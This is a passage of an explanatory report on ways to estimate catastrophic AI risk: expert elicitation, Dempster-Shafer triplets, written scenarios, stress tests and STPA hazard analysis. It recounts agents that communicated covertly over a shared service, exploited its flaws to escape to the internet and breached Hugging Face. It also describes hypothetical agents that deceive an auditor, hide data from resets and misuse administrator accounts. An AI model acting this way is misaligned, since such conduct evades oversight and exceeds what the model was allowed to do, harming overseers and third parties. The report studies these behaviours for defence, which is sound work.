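For scenario B, organizers can get faster feedback by asking the same panel how many losses above $1 million and $10 million will occur in the coming year. For example, if the experts expect 40 losses above $10 million and only 12 occur, organizers should trust their estimate for the larger losses less. The check is indirect, because someone can be right about common losses and wrong about how quickly losses become rarer with size. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak forecast of 0.18 percent, not far from the full group's 0.3 percent. Their accuracy about the trial also doesn't show that they were right about outbreaks.

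### What to record, and how to recognise a bad panel

An elicited probability is hard to interpret once it has lost its context. The developer should keep the following with each one:

- The exact event, the period it covers, and the source that will determine whether it happened.
- The assumed model, access, safeguards and comparator, so that "with AI" means the same thing to every reader.
- The date and the evidence the experts had, since a new model or trial can make the estimate obsolete.
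- Every expert's four answers and reasons from both rounds, along with the method used to combine them.
- Who chose the experts, how many declined, and which of them have a financial interest in the release.
- What finding would make each expert double or halve the estimate.

For scenario B, "a 3 percent risk of major ransomware" would fail most of these requirements. A usable entry would state the chance that at least one ransomware attack in 2027 causes a loss above $100 million, according to a named insurer's records, if the developer releases the model with its planned safeguards. A second entry would state the chance of the same event if the developer does not release the model, because the difference between the two is the risk the release adds.

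Some faults show up in the answers themselves. An expert who gives 2 percent for both one year and five years has probably ignored the period, since a constant yearly risk of 2 percent comes to almost 10 percent over five years. An expert who gives the same range for a familiar step and an unprecedented one may be answering without considering each step separately. Estimates are also suspect if they change greatly when organizers replace "1 percent" with "1 in 100", or ask for the chance that the event will not happen.

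Other faults concern the group. If everyone moves towards the most senior member's estimate in the second round and nobody cites a new fact, they have probably conformed. If all the experts work for the developer or belong to the same small circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. Organizers can test for this by putting the same questions to a second panel that someone else has chosen. If the two panels' ranges don't overlap, the choice of experts has determined the estimate, and the developer should not base a release on either panel's figure alone.

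## Stating belief, plausibility and ignorance instead of one probability

To find out how much evidence is behind an expert's probability, Lohn proposes also asking the expert how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers don't have to add up to 100 percent, and whatever is left over is the expert's ignorance.

Lohn's brief, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published in May 2026, applies Dempster-Shafer theory to AI risk. Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976. The theory lets an analyst give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing that weight among them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system with three parts that could have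 caused a failure. An expert on part A gives it a 30 percent chance of being the cause but knows nothing about B and C. She can assign the other 70 percent to "B or C" without splitting it between them.

### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and has not seen the other three. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

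- How far does the evidence support a star? The observer has seen a star on one face out of six, so the belief in a star is 1/6, or 17 percent.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Two faces cannot produce a star and the other four could, so its plausibility is 4/6, or 67 percent.
- How likely is a star? One in three of the faces seen so far has a star. If the unseen faces are similar, the probability is 1/3, or 33 percent.

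A belief of 17 percent in a star does not mean 83 percent confidence that the die will show a blank, because the observer has seen only two blank faces. The plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star:

Plausibility of a star = 1 − belief in no star = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen faces. Looking at one of them would narrow the gap to 2/6, whatever was on it. Once the observer had seen all six, the belief, plausibility and probability would be equal, and chance would be the only remaining source of uncertainty.

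Lohn thinks severe AI risks resemble a die with mostly unseen faces. He cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. That frequency is fairly precise, but nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would follow a model's advice. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so Scenario B, the ransomware loss above $100 million, needs this method less than human extinction does. Some parts of Scenario B are still largely unknown, though, such as how many gangs would adopt a new model.

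### Three numbers for each expert

Lohn records each expert's view as a confidence triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet, with a star in place of a catastrophe, is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn uses only the first two numbers:

p = C ÷ (C + N)

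Very different triplets can therefore produce the same probability.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and sees a one-in-four chance, like drawing a spade from a full pack of cards. More research would not change the estimate, so a decision-maker has to judge whether a one-in-four risk is acceptable. The second expert has almost no evidence. A single good study could move this estimate close to 0 or 1, so the decision-maker has a strong reason to commission one before acting.

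The formula should not be used when experts have very little evidence. Someone with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] has a faint suspicion and no evidence against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 1. Leaving out ignorance amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence already seen. Another convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give the second expert in the table a probability of 0.499 instead of 0.25.

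An interviewer who already has an expert's probability needs only one more answer, such as the plausibility, to calculate the triplet. If the expert gives a probability of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.9, then N is 0.1, C is 0.1 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.033, and I is 0.867. The result will be wrong if the expert said "probability" but meant belief, a confusion Lohn thinks is common.

An analyst can also allow for an expert's limited reliability. Suppose the expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers her 30 percent reliable. The analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

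Triplets might also help show where forecasters disagree. The concerned and skeptical forecasters, who gave probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001, could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce those probabilities. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they did not know. However, nobody asked them the extra questions, and Lohn infers from their arguments that their beliefs probably did differ.

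### Combining two experts

Suppose two independent experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent, and neither assigns any weight to ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst combines them by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
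| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1:

C = 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.29) = 0.042

N = 0.68 ÷ (1 − 0.29) = 0.958

No ignorance remains, so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. A rule that Ron Yager proposed in 1987 moves the conflict into ignorance instead. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

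If the experts had no evidence against catastrophe and assigned the rest to ignorance, their triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both rules would then give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. The same figures of 15 and 20 percent can therefore lead to a combined belief of 0.03, 0.042 or 0.32.

It may seem odd that Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent when neither expert went below 15. The rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence that is mostly against catastrophe, and two such sources are stronger than one. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the same answer. But it does so only if catastrophe was as likely as not before either expert looked at the evidence. Suppose instead that both experts started from a probability of 1 percent, and that each then found separate evidence that raised it, to 15 percent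 for one and 20 percent for the other. In terms of odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance that it won't happen), the combined result is:

(0.15 ÷ 0.85) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 4.4

Odds of 4.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 81 percent. An analyst who wants to combine independent experts' estimates should therefore ask what probability each expert would have given before seeing the evidence.

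### Choosing a rule

Sentz and Ferson consider Dempster's rule suitable when all the sources are reliable and their conflict is small or doesn't affect the decision. They prefer Yager's rule as relevant conflict grows, because it keeps the conflict visible. Lohn similarly suggests Yager's rule for cases where experts disagree because each knows only part of the subject. If Yager's rule produces a very high level of ignorance, Sentz and Ferson advise analysts to ask whether they should combine the sources at all.

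Dempster's rule can fail badly when sources conflict strongly. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99 percent chance of concussion and a 1 percent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and gives the tumour a belief of 1, which means certainty. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance. This is less dangerous, but it also discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely.

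Much of the trouble comes from treating both doctors as infallible. If the analyst considers each 90 percent reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 47 percent each and the tumour about 1 percent, with 5 percent left as ignorance. Allowing for unreliability has a similar effect on Lohn's two experts. If each is 30 percent reliable, Dempster's rule gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] and Yager's gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516], so the choice of rule hardly matters.

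Neither rule is suitable for experts who rely on the same evidence. Suppose ten experts read the same test report and all arrive at [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule combines these into about [0.06, 0.89, 0.05]. Ignorance falls from 70 to 5 percent and certainty that no catastrophe will occur rises from 24 to 89 percent, because the rule treats one report as ten independent pieces of evidence.

When experts share the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of their triplets and rescales the results to sum to 1. Pooling ten identical triplets therefore gives the same triplet. For his two experts at 30 percent reliability, whose triplets are [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], pooling gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. One drawback is that a zero from any one expert makes the pooled figure zero, so if nine experts have some certainty in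 catastrophe and the tenth has none, the pooled figure for C is zero.

Real panels fall between the two cases, since AI experts read many of the same papers but also have private experience. An analyst can calculate the result both ways. If the results would lead to different decisions, it is more useful to find out how much evidence the experts share than to refine their numbers.

### Probability intervals and probability boxes

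A simpler way to express ignorance is a probability interval, which gives only the lowest and highest values consistent with the evidence. Suppose attackers get past a model's refusals in 10 to 30 percent of attempts and, when they do, get past its output filter 20 to 50 percent of the time. (The numbers in this part are illustrative.) Attackers would therefore defeat both safeguards in 2 to 15 percent of attempts. The calculation needs no assumption about which values inside the ranges are more likely. But multiplying many intervals soon gives a range too wide to use, as it does with the bands in a risk model.

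Intervals can express some kinds of knowledge that Dempster-Shafer theory cannot. Suppose each of two safeguards fails half the time, and nobody knows whether they tend to fail together. Both could fail at once anywhere from 0 to 50 percent of the time. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) shows that no assignment of belief can represent both the exact failure rates and complete ignorance about how the failures are related. This kind of partial knowledge is common in safety testing because testers often examine safeguards one at a time.

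A probability box applies the same idea to a quantity such as a financial loss. For each size of loss, it gives lower and upper limits on the probability of a larger one. Suppose analysts consider three kinds of major ransomware attack equally likely, and know the loss from each only as a range: $10–80 million, $60–150 million and $120–400 million.

| Loss above | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
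|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2/3 | 1 |
| $100 million | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $200 million | 0 | 1/3 |

Only the third range lies entirely above $100 million, so the probability of exceeding that sum is at least 1/3. The second range extends above $100 million too, so the probability could be as high as 2/3. Plotting these lower and upper limits for every sum gives the edges of the box. In this example, the limits are also the belief and plausibility of exceeding each sum, so the two methods agree.

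### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic reasoning, interprets belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove it. He argues that this is the wrong quantity to ask for. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, which may be much higher than the probability of being able to prove it.

Pearl's sandwich example shows a problem with relying on belief. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50 percent, but his belief that he will win is zero, because he doesn't know what is in the sandwich and so neither side of the coin would prove that he has won. If Mary tells him it is ham, his belief rises to 50 percent, because one side of the coin would now prove it. The same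 happens if she says turkey. Paul therefore knows in advance that either answer will raise his belief. A developer that relied on belief in this way could pay for a test that would change its assessment equally whether the model passed or failed.

Belief and plausibility can also conceal ignorance. In another puzzle that Pearl uses, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. The first prisoner's chance of being guilty now depends on how the jailer chooses when both of the others are innocent. Since nobody knows this, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule sets both belief and plausibility at exactly 1/2, leaving no gap between them to show that the jailer's method is unknown.

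For this reason, belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. They are bounds for the die, which must have between one and four stars. Sentz and Ferson describe them as bounds in general, but Lohn warns that they may not be once an analyst combines conflicting sources. In his calculation, two experts gave estimates of 15 and 20 percent, and Dempster's rule combined these into a belief and plausibility of 4.2 percent. According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, most of the specialists who replied to his paper agreed that the theory does not represent ignorance as a range of possible probabilities.

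Pearl instead asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. He translates "the evidence supports this to degree s" into a ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − s). Evidence that supports a catastrophe to degree 0.8 is then five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which raises a prior probability of 1 percent to about 4.8 percent. Dempster's rule gives the same result if the analyst enters the original 1 percent as another source. The two methods therefore differ mainly when the analyst leaves that figure out, in which case the belief would be 80 percent.

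Pearl does see a use for the theory. He calls it "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered" and thinks it could help translate what people say about evidence into ratios like this one. He also accepts that people sometimes want to know the probability of proof, as when the manager of a building project asks how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design. A regulator that requires developers to prove that a model is safe might also want to know how likely they are to succeed.

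Lohn does not try to refute these objections. He acknowledges that having several rules that give strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and he cites Pearl's remark about the rich language to support his own proposal. The remark supports asking experts about the evidence for and against an event, but it does not support combining their answers with Dempster's or Yager's rule.

### Whether a probability distribution can express ignorance

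A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can reply that ordinary probability can already express ignorance through a distribution over the possible values. For the die, suppose each unseen face has a one-in-three chance of having a star. The chance of rolling a star is then 1/6 with a probability of 30 percent, 2/6 with 44 percent, 3/6 with 22 percent and 4/6 with 4 percent. The average is 1/3, as in Lohn's example. This distribution covers the same range as belief and plausibility but also shows that the upper end is unlikely.

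Ignorance also affects how much a probability changes with new evidence. Suppose one team has seen an AI agent escape its test network in 100 of 400 runs, and another has seen it escape in 1 of 4. Both estimate the rate at 25 percent. If the agent escapes in each team's next run, the first team's estimate rises to 25.2 percent (101 of 401) and the second team's to 40 percent (2 of 5). A fuller statement of their original probabilities would have shown that the second team knew much less.

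Lohn accepts that distributions improve on single numbers and that people already know how to use them. He objects that they impose a structure analysts can rarely justify, such as a bell curve or an equal chance for every value. In the die example, the one-in-three chance that each unseen face is a star is an assumption. An even chance would be just as easy to defend, and it would raise the probability of a star from 33 to 42 percent.

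Treating unknown possibilities as equally likely also makes the answer depend on how the analyst lists them. In the failed-system example, an expert who divides the unassigned 70 percent equally gives parts B and C 35 percent each. If an engineer then points out that C consists of six separate parts, the expert has to give 10 percent to B and to each of those six. B now looks much less likely to be the cause, although nobody has learned anything about it. If the expert instead assigns the 70 percent to the whole group, the belief in B stays at 0 and its plausibility at 70 percent. The dependence on listing matters for AI scenarios because someone can always divide an entry into several.

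A careful Bayesian can respond by trying several reasonable distributions and reporting the range of results, which is close to a probability interval. The choice between the two approaches then matters less to a developer than whether the range reflects every assumption that informed critics would defend.

### Problems in practice

Experts have little practice at judging belief and plausibility, whereas forecasters have spent years learning to estimate probabilities and checking their estimates against events. Lohn acknowledges that the new questions may therefore produce less accurate answers. He thinks they could also produce more accurate ones, because a juror may find it easier to judge whether a witness is reliable than whether the accusation is true, and the same might hold for experts on AI. There have been too few catastrophes to test which questions get more accurate answers, and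 Lohn hopes that remains the case.

Triplets are also harder to check than probabilities. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends probabilities for unprecedented events partly because forecasters put their reputations behind them. An expert who answers [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] puts little of her reputation at risk, because the answer is compatible with almost any outcome. Organizers could also ask her for triplets on more frequent events, such as ransomware losses above $1 million. If she claims near-total ignorance where good records exist, her claimed ignorance about catastrophes may also reflect a lack of effort.

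Near-total ignorance also makes almost every scenario plausible. If a developer lists 50 new ways AI agents could cause a disaster, and nobody has evidence against any of them, all 50 have a plausibility close to 1, so the figures do not show which to investigate first. For scenario C, damage by a route nobody has described, experts cannot say what would count as evidence, so its plausibility will stay near 1 however well a model does in tests. Lohn thinks alarmingly high plausibility may motivate stronger policies. It could equally lead people to ignore the number, since it would be high for every new technology nobody had studied.

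People can also select whichever number suits them. A developer could report a 0.1 percent belief in catastrophe while a critic cites its plausibility of 99.7 percent, and both could be telling the truth because the two figures can come from the same triplet. Anyone who publishes either figure should therefore publish all three parts of the triplet, along with the evidence behind C and N.

Strat (1990) notes in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that the theory also lacks a formal procedure for making decisions, and that any theory needs a further assumption to recommend an action when information is insufficient. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a developer acting on belief would treat the risk as 1 in 1,000, while one acting on plausibility would treat the catastrophe as almost certain.

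## Using written scenarios and stress tests when no odds can be given

When experts know almost nothing about a possible catastrophe, any probability they give is close to a guess. A developer can still describe the catastrophe in detail, work out how much damage it would do, and check whether anything would stop it. Insurers, banks and safety engineers already do this, mostly without estimating how likely the event is.

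### Separate teams for the story and the odds

Carpenter and colleagues would keep the odds, but only for catastrophes that someone has first described in detail. They call their process dark speculation, and it runs in rounds:

1. A team of writers describes one catastrophe, including which people and AI systems act, what each of them does, and in what order.
2. Insurance underwriters, who assess risks and set the price of covering them, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
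3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The writers' organization adds the two sets of estimates together and publishes the total along with the story.
5. The writers describe another catastrophe, and the process repeats.

The most useful scenarios include a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, because that point shows where a safeguard could go.

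Each round moves an event from the class that nobody has imagined to the class that someone has. If the event later happens, it moves to the observed class. The total loss by time t is the sum of the losses from every catastrophe so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If one kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The estimate that decision-makers receive is the sum of these products over every kind that has been observed or imagined. It leaves out kinds that nobody has imagined, because nobody has a λ or ξ for them.

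The following figures are invented.

| Event | Class | Rate | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents damage one company's systems | Observed | Once in 5 years | $50 million | $10 million |
| First written scenario | Imagined | Once in 50 years | $500 million | $10 million |
| Second written scenario | Imagined | Once in 200 years | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Third written scenario | Imagined | Once in 1,000 years | $10 billion | $10 million |

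The full estimate is $40 million a year, and an analyst who used only past events would say $10 million. Carpenter and colleagues compare their process with a slightly better analyst, who has no formal process but notices a share π of the imagined risk. If π is 20 percent, this analyst's estimate is $16 million, which is $24 million too low by the standard of the full estimate:

Shortfall = (1 − π) × expected loss from imagined events = 0.8 × $30 million

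This analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If catastrophes arrive independently and all those of the same kind cost the same amount, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is $354 million with all three scenarios counted in full, but only $160 million in the analyst's version. The $10 billion scenario supplies about four-fifths of the variance, although it adds no more to the expected loss than the others.

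### What the mathematics proves

Carpenter and colleagues prove that a less systematic analyst's estimate falls below the one the full process would give, but not that it falls below the true risk. Suppose the underwriters set all three imagined rates ten times too high. Those scenarios would actually cost $3 million a year on average, making the correct total for the four events $13 million. The estimate from the analyst who had barely considered them would be $3 million too low, and the full process's estimate would be $27 million too high. The proof allows underwriters to misjudge the size of a loss, but only if their errors cancel out on average.

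Another result is that the writers should keep adding scenarios as long as the next one is worth the resources needed to write and assess it, and the benefit is likely to be largest in the early rounds. The calculation assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new weakness. They report no trial of the whole process on AI and suggest running it to find out whether it is useful.

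The proposal uses separate teams because a writer's job is to make a catastrophe convincing, which is poor preparation for judging how unlikely it is. Underwriters can use a story to estimate the loss and still give it odds close to zero. But the mathematics depends on the teams being independent, and two real teams might read the same news and share the same fears. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, the process can make an estimate worse. A scenario with a $1 trillion loss adds $1 million to the expected yearly loss at odds of one in a million, but $1 billion at one in a thousand. The second figure is 25 times the total for everything in the table, so one exaggerated number could lead a regulator to ban a model.

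The underwriters also need to know how much of the story must come true for the event to count. An attack on a named street at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. If 100 variants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance that one of them happens is about 1 in 1,000. Underwriters who estimate only the exact story would then give about a hundredth of the probability that matters for the decision. Carpenter and colleagues treat how much detail to include as an open question, since detail makes the loss easier to estimate but narrows the event.

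### An attack that insurers have to model

The precedent for this proposal comes from terrorism insurance. Through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the US government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Congress required the Treasury to collect data from insurers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). As part of this, larger insurers have to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. The attack has been a new one every year (Federal Register, 2026).

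The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over a cluster of data centres in Virginia and simultaneously use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The Treasury fixes the assumptions that insurers might otherwise dispute, such as how much damage the blast does at different distances and what share of workers die. A quarter of the cloud services return after 18 hours, and further quarters after 36, 72 and 168 hours, so the average outage lasts about three days. Each insurer chooses the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. It then reports its total loss and how that loss would be divided among its customers, itself, its reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) and the government.

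The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is, so the precedent supports only half of the proposal. It shows that underwriters can routinely estimate losses from an event described in detail that has never happened, but it isn't evidence that they could estimate the odds of that event.

Even the losses would be harder to estimate for AI. Insurers have records of the buildings, payrolls and policy limits they cover, but a developer has no list of everyone who depends on the systems its agents might damage. The estimated loss also depends on the assumptions written into the scenario. If cloud services took twice as long to return, an insurer's losses from interrupted business could roughly double, which might bankrupt an insurer that could have paid the original amount.

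### Asking whether the system would withstand the event

Banks and insurers face similar exercises. The US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical severe recession, projecting whether they would still have enough capital afterwards. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has its insurers estimate their losses from a set of described disasters, such as a major hurricane. Both exercises are meant to show whether the institution would withstand the event.

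Suppose a bank's capital equals 12 percent of its assets and the rules require at least 4.5 percent. (The numbers in this part are illustrative.) If the imaginary recession would cost the bank 6 percent of its assets, it passes the test with roughly 6 percent left. If the recession would cost 8 percent, only roughly 4 percent is left, so the bank fails the test and has to raise capital or take fewer risks. The regulator can act on that result without knowing whether the chance of such a recession is 1 percent or 10 percent.

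Likelihood still matters when choosing a scenario. Regulators test banks against a recession rather than an asteroid strike because they judge a recession credible enough to prepare for and severe enough to be worth testing. This judgement is much rougher than a probability, but it can be wrong in the same ways.

AI developers have no equivalent of a capital requirement, so they have to define what withstanding a disaster means. For a scenario in which agents escape from a test network, they might measure how long it takes to stop the agents. Suppose the damage would become permanent after six hours. If staff receive an alert after one hour, spend two hours deciding what to do, and need another hour to stop the agents, the developer passes with two hours to spare. If the alert comes at night and the decision takes five hours, the total rises to seven hours and the developer fails.

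The developer can also work backwards through the same figures, in what banks and insurers call a reverse stress test. The alert and the shutdown take two of the six hours, so a decision that takes more than four hours leads to permanent damage. The developer can then run drills to find out whether its staff decide within four hours.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

A stress test needs a scenario. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding scenarios that nobody has thought of, by examining how people and machines control a system. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry, partly because a system can cause harm even when every component works as designed.

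Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI company. The company uses an AI agent to write code and run experiments without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people affected consider unacceptable, such as the theft of the company's research. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as the agent sending secret code to outsiders.
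2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what can give instructions to whom, and what information comes back. It includes staff and managers as well as software and AI monitors.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
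4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen.

One instruction in the example is the security team's order to shut the agent down. The team might never give the order, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off for too long. Mylius looks for reasons the order might come too late. Managers might want to finish urgent research, the security team might lack the authority to overrule them, or the team might wrongly believe that closer monitoring is enough. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these causes.

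In another example, a software bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody checks that the reset worked. In others, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious code, or hides information in ordinary files to use after its memory has been erased.

None of the four stages requires a probability. Analysts can instead set priorities by tracing each unsafe action to the losses it could cause. The method also makes gaps easier to spot than an open discussion does. Analysts ask four questions about each instruction in the diagram, so 24 instructions produce 96 questions, and a reviewer can see which are unanswered. But if the analyst leaves a channel out of the diagram, nobody will ask the four questions about it.

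Mylius argues that STPA takes little staff time, citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that they had found defects and that catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made the judgement with hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of online services. Mylius's AI example uses a published sketch of a safety argument, not a company's real system, and doesn't compare STPA's results with those of another structured method. Mylius recommends a small trial inside an AI developer, which would show whether STPA finds anything the developer's staff had missed.

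### The Hugging Face breach as a check on scenario lists

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face can be used to check how well a developer had anticipated a real event. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had designed its controls to prevent unauthorized internet connections and to let staff trace models' network activity. The company had therefore foreseen that an agent might try to escape.

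OpenAI had not prepared for the route the agents took. It did not want them to download software from the internet, so it gave them a shared internal service that supplied approved software. The agents used this service to leave messages for each other, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They also shared what they discovered, so later agents could build on earlier agents' work.

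OpenAI now advises organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. It also warns that agents can combine several weaknesses into an attack route that is hard to see when staff assess each weakness separately.

The events of the preceding weeks suggest that a better list of scenarios would not have been enough.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
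|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training runs left notes for each other on the shared service, and some used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents in a cybersecurity test took control of the service | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by the agents made the service fail | OpenAI took the compromised service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests |
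| July 8–13 | Agents built a new message board, found another flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the breach the next day |

By the end of May, people at OpenAI had observed agents using the shared service to communicate. Yet the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of this when the company made its repairs in early July. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that nobody forgets an observed event and that decision-makers have all the information they need about it. But in a large company, a warning can fail to reach anyone outside the team that first noticed it.

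Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. CSIS criticizes the company for fixing the immediate flaws and carrying on. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the early signs in May and June therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

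Some of what happened resembles scenarios in Mylius's 2025 analysis, which included agents opening unauthorized communication channels, hiding information in files and continuing to run because staff delayed a shutdown. This suggests that a systematic search can find important dangers before they occur, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because an analysis with 18 hazards and many more unsafe actions is likely to contain something similar to almost any later incident. The analysis also covered an agent already in use inside a company and excluded testing before deployment.

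After the breach, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards in its products would have helped. Running the same kind of cybersecurity test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also applied an automated reviewer to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own results for an attack it already understood, so they are much weaker evidence about how the safeguards would handle a new route of attack.

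### Working through scenario C

A developer can't directly test scenario C, in which damage comes by a route nobody has described, but it can keep writing down possible routes and testing the barriers in the way of each one. The following story and its figures are invented.

A company uses 500 of the model's agents to maintain the record systems of 2,000 hospitals. A licence server fails, so the agents can't finish an update. One agent finds an administrator account that lets it switch off the licence check, and leaves a note for the others. They make the same change, which also corrupts the hospitals' records. It takes four days to restore them.

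The developer next lists every condition the scenario requires. For each one, it names a barrier, a test of that barrier and a warning sign.

| What must hold | Barrier | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep trying to get around a task they cannot complete | A limit on failed attempts, after which a person takes over | Give agents impossible tasks | Agents look for tools or accounts outside their task |
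| An agent can use an administrator account | Accounts that open only what each task requires | Leave a decoy password where agents might find it | An agent uses the decoy |
| Other agents learn the shortcut | No shared space where agents can write freely | Put a harmless phrase in one agent's work | The phrase appears in another agent's work |
| The change reaches most hospitals before anyone notices | Every change goes to 20 hospitals first and waits a day | Try to send a harmless change to every hospital in a simulated network | A change reaches a 21st hospital on the first day |
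| Nobody stops the agents or restores the records quickly | Staff who can stop every agent without asking permission, and offline backups | Hold an unannounced drill | Stopping the agents takes more than 30 minutes |

The developer should then decide which barrier it relies on most. The one-day wait is a good choice because it works no matter why the agents made the change. It would also limit the damage from many routes that nobody has written down, which is the closest this method comes to addressing scenario C itself.

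A proper stress test of the wait assumes that the other barriers have already failed. If each affected hospital loses $1 million a day for four days, the damage is $80 million across 20 hospitals when the wait works and $8 billion across 2,000 when it doesn't. The developer then knows how much damage the wait could prevent, although it still can't assign odds to the scenario. Since the hospitals' supplier would operate this barrier, the developer might have to require it as a condition of access to the model.

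The barriers also need to fail independently. In the Hugging Face breach, one shared service supplied software, carried the agents' messages and gave the agents a route to the internet, so its weaknesses undermined several protections. If the hospitals' one-day wait and their offline backups depend on the same administrator account, an agent that finds the account can defeat both.

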